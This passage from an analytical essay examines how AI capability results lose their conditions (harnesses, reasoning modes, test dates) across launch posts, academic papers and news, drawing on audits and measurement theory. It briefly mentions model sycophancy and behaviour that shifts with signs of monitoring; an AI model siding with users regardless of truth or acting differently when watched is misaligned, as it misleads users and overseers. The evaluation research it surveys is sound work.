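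Changes that need no training can also reveal large gaps, as OpenAI's two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and larger token budgets did in the AI Security Institute's tests. But readers can't use either result to correct scores for other models and benchmarks.

Extra scaffolding can also make a result worse. The tool that Su and colleagues built and the second copy of Gemini should both have helped with Tower of Hanoi, but a tester who had started with either would have reported a lower limit than one who simply asked for the moves. Using an agent harness therefore does not prove good elicitation unless the tester also reports what happened without it.

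Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, has described a related "evals gap", in which developers may not have enough of the tests they would need to make rigorous safety claims as models improve. Better elicitation wouldn't close that gap if no suitable test exists.

A usable report of a failure includes what the tester tried. The Apple study's result could be reported as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing out every move without code, almost never solved Tower of Hanoi with 8 or more disks within 64,000 tokens, even when given the algorithm." This is longer than "AI can't reason", but it lets readers see that a code interpreter or a newer model might change the result.

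A report that a model cannot do a task should also give the number of attempts. If a model fails all 25 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. That hardly matters for a puzzle, but it matters for a cyberattack that someone can retry, because a 10% success rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

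## How systematic the loss of context is

The cases of Apple's puzzles, GPT-4's bar exam and Astra's grid games show that a capability result can lose its conditions, but not how often this happens. People who call the problem systematic may mean that it is frequent, that it biases claims in one direction, or that standard formats and incentives produce it. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, half of all headlines could leave out the harness but make models look worse as often as better, or only one in a hundred could leave it out, but always to the model's advantage.

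Readers who knew that claims were usually inflated could discount all of them, but if the errors went both ways, they would have to look up the conditions behind each claim. Changing the reporting formats would help only if the formats contributed to the errors.

### Five cases side by side

| Case | What went missing | Where it first went missing | Effect on the claim | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
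| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | The harness behind the 99.9%, and the different harness behind the scores beside it | The opening and results table of OpenAI's launch post, then news reports | More capable | The Next Web corrected its own coverage after three days |
| METR's time horizons | The 50% success rate, the kind of task, and that the hours are human hours | News reports and popular retellings | Mostly more capable | METR published a note on misreadings, but they continued |
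| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker | The researchers' help and the failed login | OpenAI's system card, then the press and Harari | More autonomous | ARC Evals published the transcript, but Harari later told the story without the help |
| Risk levels in biology and cybersecurity | "Precautionary", or "with the right tools and access" | An opening summary in OpenAI's system card, and some headlines | Mostly more dangerous | None known, though many reports kept the qualifier |
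| Apple's puzzles | The number of disks, the ban on code and the models tested | The title of the Apple paper, then newspaper headlines | Less capable | Replies came within days, and some of them overstated the paper's errors |

In four of the cases, the company or researchers presenting the result left out context in their own document, before journalists had written about it. Sumner and colleagues measured the same pattern in university press releases. METR is the exception, because its paper gave the success rate and the kind of task, and later writers left them out.

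Four of the cases made AI look more capable or more dangerous, and one made it look less capable. But in the biology and cybersecurity case, Meta's summary of its own tests and the abstract of the novice trial both leaned slightly towards reassurance.

These cases can't give a rate, because they are well documented for the very reason that somebody noticed a problem and published the missing conditions. Few people write up a result that reached the newspapers intact. Let $r$ be the share of all results that lose an important condition, $a$ the chance that such a result becomes a well-documented case, and $b$ the same chance for a result that kept its conditions. The share of documented cases that show a loss is then

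$$\frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)b}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 0.1%. If only 5% of results lose an important condition, 91% of the documented cases will still show a loss. If half of all results lose one, 99.5% will. Five losses in five cases would be unsurprising either way, and the same is true whenever $b$ is much smaller than $a$. Selection could also make inflated claims overrepresented among the documented cases, since people who distrust AI companies have more reason to investigate an inflated claim than a modest one.

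### What academic papers leave out

Estimating how often context is lost requires a sample of papers that were not chosen for their faults. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) came much closer to such a sample by auditing academic papers that test language models. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". The search returned 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and keep the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a number. The model could also read the full text of 4,766 of these papers.

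The audit's best-known figure is that about 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class, not about the models tested. DeepSeek's own count was lower, at roughly 42%. But two people had independently coded a sample of the papers, and after an adjudication of their disagreements, 231 papers served as a reference. Against it, DeepSeek recognised only about 75% of class-level conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If $q$ is the true share, then

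$$0.42 \approx 0.75q + 0.05(1-q)$$

which gives a $q$ of about 53%. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more detailed version of this correction and give an interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The result depends somewhat on the human judgement behind it. One coder's labels alone would have given 50.2%, and the other's 58.6%.

Class-level conclusions also seem to be getting more common. In the human-coded sample, 42.4% of papers published between 2022 and 2024 drew them, compared with 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026.

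Some of these conclusions may be justified. A team that finds the same weakness in ten leading models has fair grounds for writing about language models in general. The audit codes that team's paper the same way as one that tests a single weak model, so 52.5% is the rate of broad claims, and the rate of unsupported claims must be lower by an unknown amount.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted how many papers stated the conditions of their tests.

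| Condition | Share of papers that state it | Papers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% | Full texts to which it applied |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% (111 of 524) | Full texts on reasoning models |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 2.2% (23 of 1,044) | Abstracts on reasoning models |
| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) | Full texts |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% | Full texts on models capable of it |
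| Every setting that applied | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) | Full texts |

The 21.2% for full papers is less striking than the 2.2% for abstracts, but more worrying. An abstract has room for perhaps 250 words, and readers expect to find the settings in the methods section. But nearly four in five full papers on reasoning models don't say whether the model was allowed to reason at length, so even a careful reader can't find out from the paper.

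More selective journals may do better. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in top-decile journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the test date, but only 6.3% stated whether the model had web access, which could change its answers.

### How far behind the tested models were

A reader who sees "AI cannot read heart traces" in a 2026 paper will probably assume that the researchers tested something close to the best AI of 2026. To measure how wrong that assumption is, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper they calculated

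$$\text{lag} = \text{score of the best model available at the test date} - \text{score of the best model tested}$$

The median lag was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 score 142.0 and 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. In the 746 papers that stated the test date and tested a model with a score from the index, the median lag was 3.52 points.

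Part of the difference probably comes from how Gringras and Salahshoor handled missing dates in the audit. When a paper gave no test date, or had no readable full text, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. If the test was run earlier than that, fewer strong competing models would have existed at the time, and the true lag would be smaller. Setting the delay to zero raises the median to 14.84 points, and setting it to a year lowers it to 3.83, close to the figure for papers with known dates.

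The papers that state a date may also differ from the rest. They are more common in medicine, where 28% of papers give the date, than in coding, where 5% do. They are more likely to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google than from smaller developers. Papers with readable full texts come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when the lag was smaller.

The audit doesn't separate these explanations. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers, ignoring their stated dates, could do so. A median near 10 would suggest that the rule exaggerates the lag, while one near 3.5 would suggest that more careful or better-equipped researchers wrote the dated papers. Until someone does this, "about 3 to 15 points, depending on the dates" is a fairer summary than 10.45.

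Many papers also don't say which model they used, naming only "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. The audit's main analysis assumes this was a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Choosing the model by date instead lowers the median lag to 9.01.

The lag was positive under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, but this is weak evidence of a problem. Almost no paper can test a model better than the best one available, so a positive median is close to guaranteed, as they acknowledge. Their finding that the lag grows by about 4 points a year is more informative. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the tested models were also improving, but more slowly.

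An old model is not in itself lost context. A paper that tests GPT-4 in 2025 and concludes something about GPT-4 misleads nobody. The trouble comes when several things happen together, and Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers that had all of the following:

- a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, which is about one major generation
- basic test settings where better ones were established, or no statement about reasoning or tools
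- a conclusion about AI as a class, with no human or professional comparison

In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if meeting either half of the last condition is enough. Most of this difference comes from the choice of definition, not uncertainty in the data.

Gringras and Salahshoor note that a result can be correct even if the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not re-run any of the tests, so they can't tell whether a newer model or an undisclosed setting would have changed any conclusion. A paper that didn't report the reasoning mode may have used the best one. The audit also departed from its published plan in a few ways. For example, its two human coders agreed less often than the plan required on which model a paper mainly tested. The plan called for a pause and a fresh round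 of coding, but Gringras and Salahshoor revised the rule and carried on.

### Negative results did not lag more

Pessimistic papers may plausibly be pessimistic because they tested old models. If so, the claim "AI fails at this task" would need a larger correction than "AI succeeds". To test this, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the lag in papers with negative conclusions to the lag in papers with positive ones, adjusting for field, year and journal. They planned the test before they saw the data.

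The test did not reject the null hypothesis that the lag is no larger in negative papers. Models in negative papers lagged by 0.29 points less than those in positive papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 less to 0.20 more. This interval is narrow on a scale where a model generation is about 12 points, so it leaves little room for a large effect in the expected direction. However, errors in classifying the conclusions could have hidden part of an effect, and the analysis omitted two planned controls, for the type of author affiliation and the type of venue.

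This comparison is between papers, so the lag may still affect what readers believe. A positive result from an old model can understate current systems, just as a negative one can. If a paper reports that AI gets 70% of diagnoses right, and the model is two years old, a reader who takes 70% as the current figure will probably guess too low.

### How researchers design benchmarks

Some context is missing before anyone reports on a result. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other 84%, the researchers had not calculated a margin of error, so journalists had none to report. On GPQA Diamond, the margin of error was wide enough to explain a 6-point gap.

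The review also found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These findings describe how researchers build and justify tests, not how often anyone misreports the scores.

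The 47.8% figure then lost part of its meaning, starting in the paper itself. The figure is a share of the definitions given, so it corresponds to about 37% of all the papers ($0.782 \times 0.478$), but a later passage applies it to all benchmarks. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), states that around half of the benchmarks measured abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". That is a different fault from the one the reviewers counted, because a contested definition can be clear. The slip in the press release is small, and the heading above it does mention contested definitions.

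### What companies disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. They conclude that earlier progress on transparency has reversed.

Some of the 17-point fall between the two averages could come from changes in how the assessment was done and which companies it covered. The team rewrote the questions for 2025, adding some about training data and monitoring, and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. It also had to collect the information itself for six companies that did not submit a report.

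The team lists falls for six companies that it scored in both years. Comparing the same companies removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the new questions. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some evidence of decline is more direct. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. A real decline at several companies therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

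Most of the index covers subjects other than test conditions, such as energy use, data workers' pay and the number of users. Only three of its questions concern whether a company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its evaluations. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluation results but often give too little detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

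The index's own results have lost their context in later reports. Its abstract mentions the new questions and companies just before it gives the two averages. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presents the fall from 58 to 40 as a decline in disclosure, without mentioning the new questions or companies alongside the figures. *Frontier Lag*, a paper about missing qualifiers, does the same. Both take the figures from Stanford HAI's yearly report, not from the index.

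Fewer audits cover developers' reports on their own models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites one by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, which compares what recent model reports disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks with a proposed reporting standard called STREAM. The audit's scope is too narrow to give a disclosure rate for model reports in general. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardised summaries of test results, warns of another limit to counting disclosures, which is that a complete description of a test is no evidence that the test was good.

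### Is the loss frequent?

Missing conditions are common in academic papers on language models. That much is clear from the full-text figures, even if the audit's coding is off by several points. Whether *harmful* omissions, which would change the reader's conclusion, are common is a separate matter. The share of papers with a harmful omission is

$$P(\text{omitted}) \times P(\text{matters} \mid \text{omitted})$$

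About 79% of papers on reasoning models don't report the reasoning mode. The audits don't measure how often that setting would have changed a paper's conclusion. If it would have done so in a tenth of the papers that omit it, about 8% of papers on reasoning models would have a harmful omission. If it would have done so in half of them, the share would be about 39%.

Gringras and Salahshoor do illustrate the second. They apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using a weaker harness, to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which together reduce it to 9.9%. But the three downgrades they took from direct measurements also involve switching to an older model, and they estimated the other six from similar experiments. They assume that each downgrade has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. The calculation is a reasonable warning that small handicaps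 can add up, but it can't show how often they do.

Nobody has measured how often launch posts, news reports and policy papers leave out the conditions under which a result was obtained. The cases suggest that accurate and inaccurate versions of a result usually circulate together, as they did after Astra's launch.

### Is it biased in one direction?

The evidence suggests that lost context misleads readers in different directions depending on the kind of document. Companies announcing a model tend to lead with its best figure, so readers who miss the conditions overestimate the model. Academic papers tend to test older models, often with basic settings, so readers who take their conclusions as current underestimate AI. In the *Frontier Lag* sample, 10,341 papers tested a model below the frontier, and only 153 tested one above it.

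*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes how some developers report dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards already applied, which makes those models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. It also describes companies comparing their models with outdated scores from competitors. A company could therefore overstate a model's ability in its marketing and understate it in its safety report. OpenAI's tests of Astra without safeguards are an exception to this pattern.

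A reader who discounted every claim about AI by the same amount would judge companies' launch posts more accurately but academic papers less accurately, so it would be wrong to describe the loss of context as general hype or general scepticism. The finding about launch posts is much less secure, because it rests on a handful of chosen cases, whereas the finding about papers rests on a large audit.

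### Do formats and incentives produce it?

A shortage of space can't explain why most full papers omit the reasoning mode, but it may help explain why abstracts and headlines do. The difference between 2.2% and 21.2% for this setting seems to support that, though the two figures cover different sets of papers and models.

Custom may explain more, because papers usually describe their prompts, which researchers have had to choose since the first language models, but seldom describe tools or reasoning modes, which are newer. The share of papers that disclose every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the early months of 2026, which is consistent with authors slowly learning a new habit. Medicine has several reporting guidelines for AI studies, and medical papers give test dates far more often than coding papers do. But coding papers more often disclose every applicable setting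 (2.4% compared with 1.3%), so the two fields seem to differ in custom rather than in overall care.

The case that incentives contribute to the loss of context rests mostly on argument. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and identified misaligned incentives and commercial competition among the recurring problems. They looked for critical papers by starting from one well-known critique and following its citations, so the review shows what worries critics, not how common the problems are. Gringras and Salahshoor leave open why authors write about "AI" in general, but suggest that some may believe their model is representative, some may be following the usual style of an abstract, and some may want attention.

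The Transparency Index provides a little evidence that incentives are not the whole explanation. In 2025 IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, although both sell AI models. Wan and colleagues infer that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company values it, and less on pressures common to the industry. But differing incentives could also explain the wide range of scores, since IBM sells mostly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation than the public does. Wan and colleagues themselves use incentives to explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score and gain little from a high one.

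There is therefore some measured evidence that formats and customs cause conditions to be left out, but little for the plausible argument that incentives do. None of the audits compares similar authors or companies under different rules, which would be the most direct way to test either explanation. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, and plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they note that linking any improvement to the checklist would require a separate study.

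### The missing study

None of these audits follows a result from one document to the next. *Frontier Lag* measures what papers omit but, as its authors point out, doesn't trace any citation chains. Greenberg, like Sumner and colleagues, did follow claims between documents, but only in medical research.

A similar study of AI could begin with every capability result in the model reports published over a year and draw a random sample, so that famous mistakes had no better chance of selection than forgotten successes. Researchers would list the conditions of each result, then find the announcements, headlines and policy papers that repeated it and record which conditions were still there. To estimate the share of results that lost a condition to within 5 percentage points, they would need about

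$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

results. About 100 would be enough for a margin of 10 points.

Coding the texts for the conditions they state would show how often conditions are dropped, and at which stage. To learn which omissions matter, and whether they make a model look more or less capable, the researchers would also have to re-run some of the tests with the missing condition changed. If the sample included results that no later text mentioned, they could also check whether claims without conditions get more coverage, as one would expect if dropping conditions attracts attention.

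Policy papers would be the hardest part, because they often cite another summary instead of the original report, and a result can take several years to appear in one. Researchers would have to re-run the tests soon after a model's release, before anyone knew which results would become famous, because developers eventually withdraw old models.

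## When a result can be ascribed to the model

Many of the results in these cases changed when someone changed the harness, the prompt or the budget. A sceptic could conclude that capability scores never tell us anything about the model itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's score varies with the configuration.
2. Anything that varies with the configuration is not an intrinsic property of the model, meaning a property it has in itself, whatever its surroundings.
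3. Therefore a score reports no intrinsic property of the model.

The first premise is generally true, although the size of the effect ranges from undetectable (prompt wording on GPQA Diamond) to 37 points (the gap between Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3). The second premise is more doubtful.

### A fragile glass in bubble wrap

A wine glass in bubble wrap survives a fall that would otherwise break it, but it is still fragile, which is why someone wrapped it. Fragility is a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions, such as when something strikes the bare glass.

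The second premise is therefore true of the score, but it may be false of the property the score is evidence for. A score is like a count of the glasses that broke in a shipment. The count depends on the packing and how roughly the movers handled the crates, but someone who knows those conditions can still use it to estimate how fragile the glasses are.

Even if this reply is right, some capabilities may not be intrinsic to the model. A key loses its power to open a particular door when the owner changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. A model's ability to book flights on a particular website may similarly depend on the website. Dispositions are also too easy to ascribe if any conditions count. A steel bar breaks under enough force, but nobody calls it fragile, and almost any model can solve a puzzle if its harness contains the solution. "The model can do Y" has to mean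 that it would succeed under some suitable range of conditions, and much of the disagreement is about which conditions are suitable.

### Trying, and harder tasks

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a "conditional analysis", on which a model can do whatever it would succeed at if it tried. It is unclear what trying means for a language model, so they need a substitute. According to Burden's summary in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), they hold that a model has a capability if it succeeds when its output is best described as directed at the task.

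This analysis handles refusals well. When the released version of Astra refuses to write a cyberattack, its output isn't directed at writing one, so the refusal is no evidence that it lacks the skill. The analysis is less helpful about the harness, because "if it tried" doesn't specify how much memory or time the model has while it tries. GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably trying to win OpenAI's public ARC-AGI-3 games both before and after changes to two settings nearly tripled its score.

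Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from how scientists measure dispositions in other fields. To measure fragility, they find the force at which an object breaks. An AI tester should likewise keep the system fixed, vary whatever makes the task harder, and record how the chance of success changes. Voudouris and colleagues write this chance as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

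where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ stands for the properties of the task and its context, and $\theta$ for the system's own hidden properties. A capability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. They distinguish it from a propensity, which varies with incentives, such as signs that someone is monitoring the system.

Burden uses mazes to show why a percentage is a poor substitute for this. Suppose a system always solves mazes up to 10 squares wide and never solves larger ones. It will score 80% if four-fifths of the test mazes are small and 20% if one-fifth are. The statement "it solves mazes up to 10 squares wide" is true in both cases and predicts results on mazes outside the test.

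Voudouris and colleagues argue that the dominant methods of AI evaluation skip these steps. METR and Apple came closer than most, because METR related success to the time a task takes people, and Apple added disks to a tower one at a time. But METR's shorter tasks and the river-crossing puzzles showed that neither human time nor solution length reliably predicts difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a theory of which properties make tasks hard for AI.

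One proposal for dangerous capabilities is to measure performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without destroying it. This works only if the harmless and dangerous tasks are hard for the same reasons. The novice laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt this, because models that did well on written virology questions gave novices only uncertain help with the practical work.

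### From a score to an ability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only given some theory of what it means to be capable. Most benchmark reports rely on the simplest one, classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus random error. That may be reasonable for people, but wording and settings push a model's answers in systematic directions. Jo and Wilson therefore add further terms:

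$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed result on question $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the model's true score on it. The next terms are the effects of the wording $x_i$, of settings $h$ such as temperature, and of context $c$ such as the system prompt. The random error $\epsilon_i$ averages out as the tester adds questions, but the effect of a setting remains if the tester uses the same setting throughout. Testing several wordings of each question helps separate the effect of wording from the model's ability, but only if the effects of natural wordings average out to zero.

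To show how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families on eight tasks, using several wordings. Four tasks came from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard and four from LMEntry. They then analysed the results under four theories.

| Theory | What a higher result means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | More correct answers on average | Ranked the models much as item response theory did |
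| Item response theory | More ability, allowing for how hard the questions were | Separated some models that had similar averages, using fewer questions |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | Greater mastery of skills on the researchers' list | Lower estimates of social reasoning |
| Bayesian network | Greater mastery of skills that depend on each other | Markedly higher estimates of social reasoning |

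One Qwen model had the same accuracy at recognising sarcasm as at detecting whether a list contains any word from a given category. Its ability, estimated with item response theory, was higher on the category task, where the questions were harder. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. A model that gets 60% right has an ability of about 0.4 if $b = 0$, and about 1.4 if $b = 1$.

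The estimates of social reasoning differed because the AI models did badly at recommending films. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain those errors. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge and attributed many of the errors to a lack of it. The AI models were the same in both analyses, so a report that a model is "good at social reasoning" on such evidence depends on the researchers' list of skills as well as the model's answers. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. Their experiment is a demonstration on a few open models, and the rankings were mostly the same under the first two theories.

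When a test was designed for people, readers may also infer a human trait from a model's score. In *Position* (2026), a separate paper from Jo and Wilson's, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a human test measures the same trait in a model only if it has "measurement invariance", meaning that people and models with the same level of the trait would give the same distribution of answers.

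A model could score like a typical person on a personality test while ignoring the questions. Many of these tests use a scale from 1 to 5 and word some statements in reverse. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 on an ordinary statement and a 2 on a reversed one, for an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

Their objection counts against claims about hidden traits, such as Harari's that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a theory of mind, but not against the claim that GPT-4 answered most of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can help show what language models can do.

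### The model or the whole system

Another view is that only whole systems have capabilities. A model's weights produce nothing until someone runs them with software, a prompt and a rule for choosing tokens. Grill similarly describes a capability as something a user, a prompt, an interface and a model accomplish together. Because people use whole systems, a claim about the model alone may also not help them.

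Weights need software to run, but it may still make sense to ascribe a capability to the model. A car engine needs fuel, yet manufacturers can state its power, measured on a test bench under fixed conditions. The figure is useful because the engine contributes about the same power in different cars. If a model likewise contributes about the same in different systems, it makes sense to ascribe the capability to the model. If its contribution changes greatly with the harness, it is better to ascribe the capability to the whole system. The answer may differ between tasks, and finding it takes experiments.

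### What survives a change of configuration

In one such experiment, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the products built on them. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical prompts to the APIs and the public chatbots of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested seven systems on questions from nine benchmarks, five times each. They turned off memory and, where possible, tools such as web search.

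Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs, and the gap for individual systems ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Some gaps on single benchmarks were much larger. GPT-5.4 Thinking did 19 points better through the API on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user whatever they say.

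Wang and colleagues also tried to make the APIs behave like the chatbots. They added publicly circulating versions of the companies' hidden system prompts, but the average absolute difference in accuracy across five models fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. An outside tester therefore can't assume that an API result describes the chatbot, even after copying the known settings. Some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models, because the companies don't disclose exactly which version answers in the chatbot.

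The ranking of the systems changed too. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but trailed it in the chatbot (88.3% to 89.0%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

That average covers very different cases. On MMLU, where the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. The range of scores on MMLU is about the size of the average API gap, while the range on AA-Omniscience is roughly 15 times that gap. Rankings therefore seem to stay similar after a change of access when the differences between models' scores are much larger than the shifts the change causes.

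Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) in eight scientific domains, each with two harnesses. The abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the base model and 1.5% to the harness, which seems to strongly support ascribing results to models.

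The abstract only partly explains the first figure. In the results section, 41.4% is the share explained by "reasoning ability", which the researchers estimated for each model in each domain from separate questions. The domain and the scope of the task account for another 30.1%. Reasoning ability is plausibly part of what a model contributes, but it isn't the same as the choice of model.

The share of variation attributed to a factor also depends on how different the compared items are. Suppose two models score 40 points apart and changing the harness moves each by 5 points. The variances are $20^2 = 400$ and $2.5^2 = 6.25$, so the harness accounts for about 1.5% of the total. If the models were only 10 points apart, the same 5-point effect would account for 20%. Ríos-García and colleagues compared a model from 2024 with a much stronger one from 2025, while their two harnesses differed mainly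 in how the model expressed its actions, so the harness was likely to account for a small share.

Other comparisons found larger effects. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI believes the harness has the "single biggest impact on the overall performance" in coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of AI agents, between its own API implementation and standard interfaces.

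Ríos-García and colleagues have better evidence that the model matters, from an experiment that gave agents part of an earlier successful attempt to start from. In routine domains, such as assembling a machine-learning workflow, one or two successful steps improved on the usual results. In domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A limit that persists despite so much help is probably a limit of the model, but three models are too few to support the paper's conclusion about current agents in general.

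### Rankings and scores

Even if scores change with the configuration, the ranking of models may be more stable. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defends a version of this claim in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). His evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Models' accuracy often changed between similar sets of images, but their ranking stayed the same. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset designed to match ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

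Hardt doesn't extend this to language models. In the image tests, every model was trained on the same data, but developers of language models choose their own training data, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on similar questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that language benchmarks give conflicting rankings of models, even when they are meant to test similar skills.

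Their remedy is to train every model on the same material for a task before testing it. In an experiment with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that this made the rankings from different benchmarks agree much better. It also made the table of scores almost "rank one", meaning that each score was close to the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. This suggests models differ in some general quality that uneven preparation had hidden.

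This is good evidence for ascribing a ranking to the models, but the extra training changes their weights. The result describes what a model could do after equal preparation, which may matter more to a developer choosing a model to train further than to a customer who will use it as sold. It also concerns agreement between different tests, so it doesn't show whether a ranking would stay the same if the same test were run with a new harness.

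### What a combined index can remove

Combining many benchmarks into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, reduces the influence of any single flawed or lucky result. If the errors in $n$ benchmarks each have standard deviation $s$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 6 points and $n$ is 9. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 2 points. If their correlation is 0.5, it has an error of about 4.5 points, and even an unlimited number of benchmarks would leave about 4.2. The errors will be correlated if the benchmarks in an index share a condition, which averaging can't remove. For example, a developer might use an unusually good harness on every test, or a small token budget might hold a model back on all of them.

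Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, provide some evidence that combining benchmark results can make findings about models more reliable. They analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In the raw scores, the benefit of a larger model varied so much with context that the average effect had a reliability of only 0.53 out of 1. When they estimated a general ability from all the benchmarks, its relationship with model size had a reliability of 0.97.

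Hardy and colleagues found patterns in the errors that ability did not explain, whichever structure they assumed. Information about who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Submitter information reflects differences in both training and documentation, so the 9% isn't an estimate of how much the harness matters.

The makers of an index also have to decide how much each subject counts. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. With a simple average over questions, a model that gained 10 points in law and lost 50 in chemistry would score higher overall. With some ways of combining rankings, adding weak models can change the order of the leaders, much as a minor candidate can change who wins an election. Zhang and Hardt, in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between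 Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more varied a benchmark's tasks were, the more sensitive its ranking was to irrelevant changes like this.

An index is therefore better evidence than any single test that a model is generally stronger, but weaker evidence that it can do a particular task. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, led overall in the 2026 puzzle study but had trouble with Tower of Hanoi.

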